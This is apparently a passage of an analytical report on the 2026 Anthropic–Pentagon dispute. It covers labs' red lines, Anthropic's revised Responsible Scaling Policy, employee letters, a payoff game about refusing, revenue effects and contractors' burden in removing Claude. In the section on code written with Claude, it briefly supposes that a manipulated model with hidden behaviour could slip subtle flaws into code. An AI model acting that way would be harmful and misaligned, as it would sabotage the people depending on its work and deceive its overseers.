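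OpenAI's public position became more specific during the dispute. In February it announced three red lines, which include both of Anthropic's, and described them as "generally shared by several other frontier labs". It said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

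| Developer | Position before February 2026 | Position afterwards | What the Pentagon may do under the known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two red lines among a longer list of restrictions | The same two red lines | No agreement |
| OpenAI | Usage policy against harming people and developing weapons | Three red lines, on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | All lawful purposes, with some written limits |
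| Google | No pledge on weapons or surveillance since February 2025 | Opposes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | Any lawful government purpose |
| xAI | No red lines known | No red lines known | All lawful use |

Three of the four developers now say they oppose roughly the same two uses, but only Anthropic gave up a contract over them. OpenAI added language on surveillance on March 2, after the public backlash, which is the best evidence that the dispute strengthened a restriction at another developer. Google's statement came with a contract that reportedly gives it no way to act on its opposition.

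### The promise Anthropic changed

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. In the 2025 version, which was in force until February 2026, the company promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable.

The policy set safeguards for each level of capability. For example, a model that could substantially help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon needed a set of protections called ASL-3, including classifiers and stronger security against theft. Anthropic switched these on in May 2025. If a model was about to reach the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

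Anthropic replaced this policy on February 24, 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

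Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

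Neither situation covers the case that seems most likely, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that case, though it may still choose to.

How much the company gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that the promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach a dangerous capability.

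Many people still understood the promise as firm. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, wrote a post about it called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). In the online discussion of the post, one critic wrote that the company's staff had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, but in the post he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment.

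Even allowing for the old policy's escape clause, the change weakens Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and needs a reason to raise them, whereas before it needed a reason to lower strong ones. The old policy also required Anthropic to use the escape clause openly, and Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. A Risk Report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was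 likely to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to CP24 (2026).

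Anthropic (2026) also found that tests rarely show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it is difficult to persuade them when nobody can be sure a model has crossed one.

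Some of the later safeguards may also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Karnofsky expected that meeting the next requirements in time would have meant pausing, perhaps for years.

He adds that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached the next level could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result. His account is a good argument against letting a developer decide whether its own model has crossed a line, but a weaker one for dropping the promise to pause, since Anthropic could have kept that promise and let outsiders make the decision.

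### Did the Pentagon dispute cause the change?

Anthropic released the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* presents the change as following the Pentagon's pressure campaign, while CP24 says it is unclear whether the two are connected. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Abandons Core Safety Pledge as Pentagon Ultimatum Looms* (2026), a hostile account, the company says it had always planned the update and the timing was a coincidence.

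The evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote on the day of the release that he had been pushing for the change "for about a year", so he started months before the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025. The new policy was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic published it with its first Risk Report, which it could hardly have prepared after meeting Hegseth that day. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

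The change also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. He wanted the two use restrictions removed, and those are in Anthropic's usage policy, not its scaling policy. The change would therefore have been an odd concession, and Anthropic refused his demand two days after making it.

Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, though, and a year of preparation explains the content of the policy better than the date of its release. The government's attitude could also have contributed to the new policy even if the contract dispute did not. Anthropic gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for the rewrite, and the same administration was pressing it to drop its red lines.

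### Later changes

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, and its published summaries of the changes don't mention the Pentagon. In April it clarified that it may pause even when it hasn't promised to. In July it went slightly further, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

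Two of the July changes are less reassuring. Anthropic now only has to share the complete Risk Report with 200 employees, whereas it previously promised it to all staff with regular clearance. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. It also decided that a model has not crossed the threshold for automated AI research if the overall pace of AI progress is steady or slowing. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, the overall pace would be unchanged, so the model would not count as "highly capable" and neither of the remaining promises to delay would apply.

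Anthropic's retreat could affect the rest of the industry, because many companies modelled their frameworks on its policy. Williams and Freund count 11 with similar ones, and worry that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or xAI has done so. The known terms of their Pentagon contracts don't require them to weaken their frameworks, since those terms cover how the military may use a model and who controls its safeguards, not when a developer must delay a release.

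A government contract could still weaken this kind of promise without changing its wording. A developer that promises to keep dangerous biological knowledge from its users relies heavily on classifiers, and Google must reportedly help adjust its filters when the government asks. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users. But it also requires a designated officer to check major contracts against the policy, which could reveal a conflict before the company signs.

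Laws may partly replace the voluntary promises. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Under these rules, a developer can't simply abandon its framework, but it still decides much of what the framework contains.

### Pressure from staff

Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to stop their companies from accepting what Anthropic had refused. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked company leaders to "continue to refuse" to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder initially reported nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Nolan (2026), in *Google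 and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, put the total at nearly 900 by March 10.

More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same red lines as Anthropic's. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. He then joined a group of 38 AI workers who filed a court brief supporting Anthropic hours after it sued. They warned that punishing a leading US developer would damage the country's competitiveness. Irpan (2026) stresses in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit Google or OpenAI to anything.

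Few people are known to have resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over its Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". At Anthropic, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned on February 11, warning of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He left before both the ultimatum and the new scaling policy, and his warning is too general to tie to either.

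The protests did not prevent any of the deals. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day news outlets reported the letter, and Google signed in April. In 2018, by contrast, several thousand Google employees helped persuade the company not to renew its Maven contract. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that a letter against Google's new deal had about a thousand signatures by May. Another person said that after Maven the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder to organise.

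Military work has also become more normal at Google since 2018, so protests may be smaller partly because the staff and their expectations have changed. Staff may have had more influence at OpenAI, which strengthened its language on surveillance within days, but the public was angry too, and nobody can separate the effect of staff pressure from that of public anger.

In July, employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) describes the statement as a request for Washington's help with a plan to slow AI development. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it had said that this kind of coordination was missing.

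### A small game about refusing

The open letter accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece 2026). A simple game with invented numbers illustrates why that fear is powerful.

Two developers sell to one buyer, who wants them to drop a limit on use. If both refuse, the buyer accepts the limit and each developer gets a payoff of 9. If both drop the limit, each gets 5. If only one drops it, that developer gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

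Each developer does better by accepting, whatever the other does. If its rival refuses, it gets 10 by accepting and 9 by refusing. If its rival accepts, it gets 5 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Both therefore accept and get 5, although each would have got 9 if both had refused.

Now suppose a developer that refuses alone wins customers worth 6, because some people admire its stand. If its rival accepts, a developer now gets 6 by refusing and 5 by accepting. If its rival refuses, it still gets 10 by accepting and 9 by refusing. In the stable result, one developer refuses and the other accepts, though the game doesn't determine which.

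If the government imposes a penalty of 8 on a developer that refuses alone, the payoff from refusing alone falls from 6 to −2, so both developers accept again.

| Version | Both refuse | One refuses, one accepts | Both accept | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or penalty | 9 each | Refuser 0, accepter 10 | 5 each | Both accept |
| Lone refuser gains customers | 9 each | Refuser 6, accepter 10 | 5 each | One refuses, one accepts |
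| Lone refuser also pays a penalty | 9 each | Refuser −2, accepter 10 | 5 each | Both accept |

With these numbers, any penalty above 1 would be enough. If the penalty also applied when the developers refused together, joint refusal would leave each with a payoff of only 1, and they would no longer want to coordinate.

The letter's organisers hoped to help by letting staff at each company know the position of staff at the other. But in the first version of the game, a developer that knows its rival will refuse still earns more by accepting. Knowing the rival's choice helps only if something else changes the payoffs, such as employees who would quit or a rival that could retaliate later.

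The simplest remedy would be for the developers to refuse together, but antitrust law, which the game leaves out, limits agreements between competitors on terms of sale. A joint refusal could expose them to a lawsuit even if their motive was safety. Each developer can announce its own red lines, and employees can sign a letter, with much less legal risk. If a statute set the limit, the developers would not need an agreement.

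The game leaves out other parts of the real situation. The Pentagon had more than two developers to choose from, so one willing supplier could have defeated a joint refusal by the rest. If every developer refused, a buyer might also turn to open models or compel them by law, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act. Developers deal with the government repeatedly, which gives them more chances to reward or punish each other than a single round does. Some developers also care about the limit itself. Anthropic refused after Hegseth had told it the penalty, so it may have doubted the threat, expected to gain customers, or valued its red lines more than the lost business.

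The game fits use restrictions better than promises to pause. Its first version is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, and Karnofsky argues that pausing is not one, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Better communication won't produce joint restraint if a company would rather race than have everybody stop.

### Does refusing help if another supplier accepts?

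A critic can argue that Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the Pentagon but not what the Pentagon could do. The events of 2026 support much of this, since OpenAI had a deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Similarly, when Google decided in 2018 to stop its Maven work, Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft took over. A developer that leaves also loses the chance to argue for better testing and to notice problems.

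Anthropic itself used this reasoning about pausing, arguing that a careful developer that stops hands control to less careful ones. In the same week, it refused the Pentagon knowing that others might accept. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic could still build frontier models and do safety research after losing one customer, but might not have been able to after a long pause. Refusing a use also keeps a company from contributing to it directly, even if someone else does the work.

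The opposing view is that a refusal can set a norm that other developers follow. Anthropic's first scaling policy set one: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and governments later drew on such policies for their laws. In 2026, Anthropic's refusal made the two uses a public issue, and OpenAI then announced red lines that included both. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, which could have made those limits a shared minimum.

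That minimum did not hold. Two months after OpenAI's deal, Google reportedly accepted a contract with no binding limits. This suggests that Anthropic's refusal did not set a strong norm among suppliers, since later contracts should then have been at least as strict as OpenAI's. The scaling policies spread when companies had little to lose by adopting them, but a developer that adopted Anthropic's red lines in 2026 risked losing the Pentagon as a customer and being excluded from its supply chain.

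Anthropic's refusal may have influenced legislators more than competitors. The bills on military AI followed within months, but other events, including the military's growing use of AI, also pushed Congress to act.

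## What happened to sales, customers and rivals?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its level a year earlier, although the Pentagon spent most of that year removing Claude. In March the company told a court it could lose billions of dollars. Its growth doesn't prove that forecast wrong, because a judge blocked the broadest measures after four weeks. The penalty also cost other companies money, especially contractors that had built Claude into their products.

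### What Anthropic predicted

If every measure stood and it could no longer do business with federal agencies or defence contractors, Anthropic expected to lose "50–100 percent" of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the same scenario, it expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

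Very little of that could have come from the government itself. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). One percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $330 million. To lose billions, Anthropic would have had to lose business from private companies that also worked for the government.

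Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, for example, works for the Pentagon and also offers Claude on its cloud. If Amazon had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic would have lost both a sales channel and a supplier of computing power.

The order was in force for 27 days before Judge Lin blocked it on March 26. In that time, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and many defence contractors looked into ending their use of Claude, but these companies did not necessarily leave. The court record describes one definite loss in some detail: a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and had no part in the dispute.

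Anthropic had good reason to describe the worst case because it made the forecast while asking for an emergency order. The worst case never happened, so nobody can say how accurate the forecast was.

### What followed

Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

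Anthropic also kept attracting investors. In late May, three months after the designation, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That valuation put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest stock offering on record and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, the Associated Press reported.

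Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares, has about 94 pages of risks. Anthropic wrote that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation, as quoted in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). It gave a similar warning about export restrictions like those that made it turn off two models in June.

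These warnings are weak evidence of actual harm. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so prospectuses tend to list everything that might go wrong.

| Forecast or fear in March 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Losing 50 to 100 percent of revenue from Pentagon-related clients | Unknown; the court blocked the broadest measures |
| Losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 | $33.24 billion in nine months; unknown how much more it would have been |
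| Business customers leaving | More than 100 worried inquiries; one switch described in the court record |
| Investors losing confidence | A $965 billion valuation in May and a record stock offering in November |

### Why growth doesn't show that the penalty was harmless

Measuring the damage requires knowing what Anthropic would have earned without the designation. If the designation cost it $1 billion in revenue in the third quarter, revenue would otherwise have been $18 billion, or about 13 times the previous year's figure instead of 12. A loss of that size would be hard to detect from the growth rate, even though it is five times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement.

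The timing of Anthropic's revenue growth gives some better evidence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter. Together with first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, this implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter right after the designation.

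According to Kedrosky's *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026), about 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and can often cut their spending quickly, without waiting for a subscription to end. If the designation had driven away a large share of them, second-quarter revenue should have shown it. It therefore seems very unlikely that commercial customers left en masse, but the total could easily hide a loss limited to defence contractors.

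Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the products: people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable's data retention rules caused problems, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage drops in the summer. These explanations fit the timing better than the March designation does, though he doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

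Anthropic could also absorb a loss better than most companies. At the end of June it had $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments. A start-up that earned half its revenue from defence contractors might not have survived four weeks of Hegseth's ban, let alone the months it takes to win a court case.

A larger company can be vulnerable too if it sells the government other things. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in its prospectus that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business. Refusing a term for Grok could also put its rocket and satellite contracts at risk. Anthropic's growth is therefore a poor guide to how refusing would affect another developer.

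### Consumers

In early March, some people removed ChatGPT from their phones and installed Claude in protest at OpenAI's Pentagon deal. It is unclear how many of them kept using Claude. Installing an app is free, so a jump in installations is weak evidence of higher sales.

The protest can't explain much of Anthropic's growth. If customers who pay by usage brought in 80 percent of first-half revenue, only about a fifth came from subscriptions and everything else, and businesses bought some of those subscriptions.

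### What contractors had to do

The designation under the 2018 supply-chain law stayed in force after Lin's March order, so companies working for the Pentagon still had to stop using Claude in that work. Four technology trade associations described the burden in April in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They were supporting Anthropic in court, named no companies and gave no total cost, but their members include many of the affected contractors, so they were well placed to explain the practical problems.

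A contractor first had to find every place where it used Claude. This is harder than checking the products and services it sells, because the restriction covers anything used to perform the contract. The associations wrote that a contractor had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract". A company might use Claude to write code, test a product's security or look for flaws in its own software, even if the finished product doesn't include Claude.

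The contractor then had to replace Claude and certify in writing that it had done so. The Pentagon's order gave contractors 180 days, but the associations said officials were asking companies to start within days or weeks. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant a temporary exemption, and the Pentagon office requesting it had to show there was no workable alternative.

Some companies found no good substitute for some of what Claude did. The associations said that, in some cases, reaching the same level of security with another model would take at least six months of development and training. Those companies would at best have barely met the 180-day deadline, even if they had started on the first day.

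### Does code written with Claude count?

Suppose a contractor makes software that tracks spare parts for the army. The restriction could affect it in three ways:

- **The software sends questions to Claude.** The contractor has to replace the model, because Claude is part of what the army is using.
- **Its engineers use Claude to write new features for the army.** This is also covered, because they are using Claude to perform the contract.
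- **An engineer used Claude to write part of the program last year.** Claude is no longer involved, but its code is still in the product.

In the last case, the associations said, contractors often can't tell which lines of code Claude helped write, and can't cleanly remove them. An engineer may have rewritten half of Claude's suggestion, and other parts of the program may now depend on it. A contractor could therefore be certifying that nothing from Claude remained without any way to check.

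The Pentagon's security argument is also much weaker for code Claude has already written. The government feared hidden behaviour in a new version of Claude, but engineers can read and test existing code, and Anthropic can't change it. A manipulated model could in theory have added a subtle flaw, but ordinary security reviews look for flaws regardless of who wrote the code. It would make sense for the Pentagon to exempt existing code that has passed such a review.

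The two supply-chain statutes also differ on tools that a contractor uses in the background. The Pentagon's rules for Section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". The 2018 law expressly includes products and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology. Lin struck down the designation under Section 3252, so the surviving designation, under the 2018 law, covers more of contractors' everyday work.

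In April, contractors also had questions about Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, such as whether a cloud company that worked for the military could still offer Claude to customers with no connection to the government. Under Lin's rulings it could, but some firms had already begun paying to rebuild their products.

These costs give developers a commercial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms. A software company that sells to both banks and the army would rather build on one model than maintain two versions of its product. If it fears a developer will quarrel with the Pentagon, it may use another developer's model in all its products. A developer that refuses the terms can therefore lose customers who have no objection to its red lines.

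### Who took the Pentagon's work

OpenAI and xAI are the only replacements that Emil Michael named for Maven. Google's strongest position was on GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon took about seven months to switch to other models. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, according to Fortune (2026). It finished moving the rest around the beginning of October, missing its deadline by only about a month even though it had started with no other frontier model on its classified networks.

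Michael's claim that Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok faster than both, is plausible. Mowshowitz, who is generally sympathetic to Anthropic, also thought Anthropic's models had fallen behind for part of the summer. But Michael compared Claude with "newer versions" of ChatGPT. If the military had stopped installing new versions of Claude while it was removing the model, Maven users were comparing a new product with an old one. A fair test would give the latest version of each model the same tasks and measure errors as well as speed.

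One US official described a much worse experience to Vincent, saying that 20 minutes with Claude, which the official pays for at home, produces as much work as four hours on government systems. The complaint is mostly about those systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it in an email inbox or build agents with it, and adding Claude to the website would not fix those problems. The remark about agents is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, unless only some staff can build them.

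The companies that replaced Anthropic have probably gained little money so far. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, little more than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Their larger gain is that the military and its contractors have rebuilt their work around other models. A contractor that spent six months replacing Claude with ChatGPT is unlikely to switch back soon, even if the courts overturn the designation.

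### More suppliers, or fewer choices?

The Pentagon said in June that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". It has made real technical progress towards that goal, because the military can now use another model if one fails or falls behind.

Michael argued for having several suppliers because the leading developer changes every month, or even every week. That is also a reason not to exclude Anthropic. If four developers are equally likely to have the best model at any time, a military that can use only one of them has the best model 25 percent of the time. With three it has the best model 75 percent of the time, and with all four it always does. The Pentagon is much better off than it was in February, but it would be better off still if it could also use Claude.

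The Pentagon has less choice of terms. All eight companies in the May agreements accepted some form of lawful use, so having more suppliers has not given it one with firm red lines. For Hegseth, this is a success, because no single company can now hold up an operation by objecting. Any supplier that later changes its mind also has less leverage. In February, the Pentagon needed seven months to replace the developer that refused. If OpenAI refused a use next year, the military could move much of the work to Grok or Gemini, which are already on its networks.
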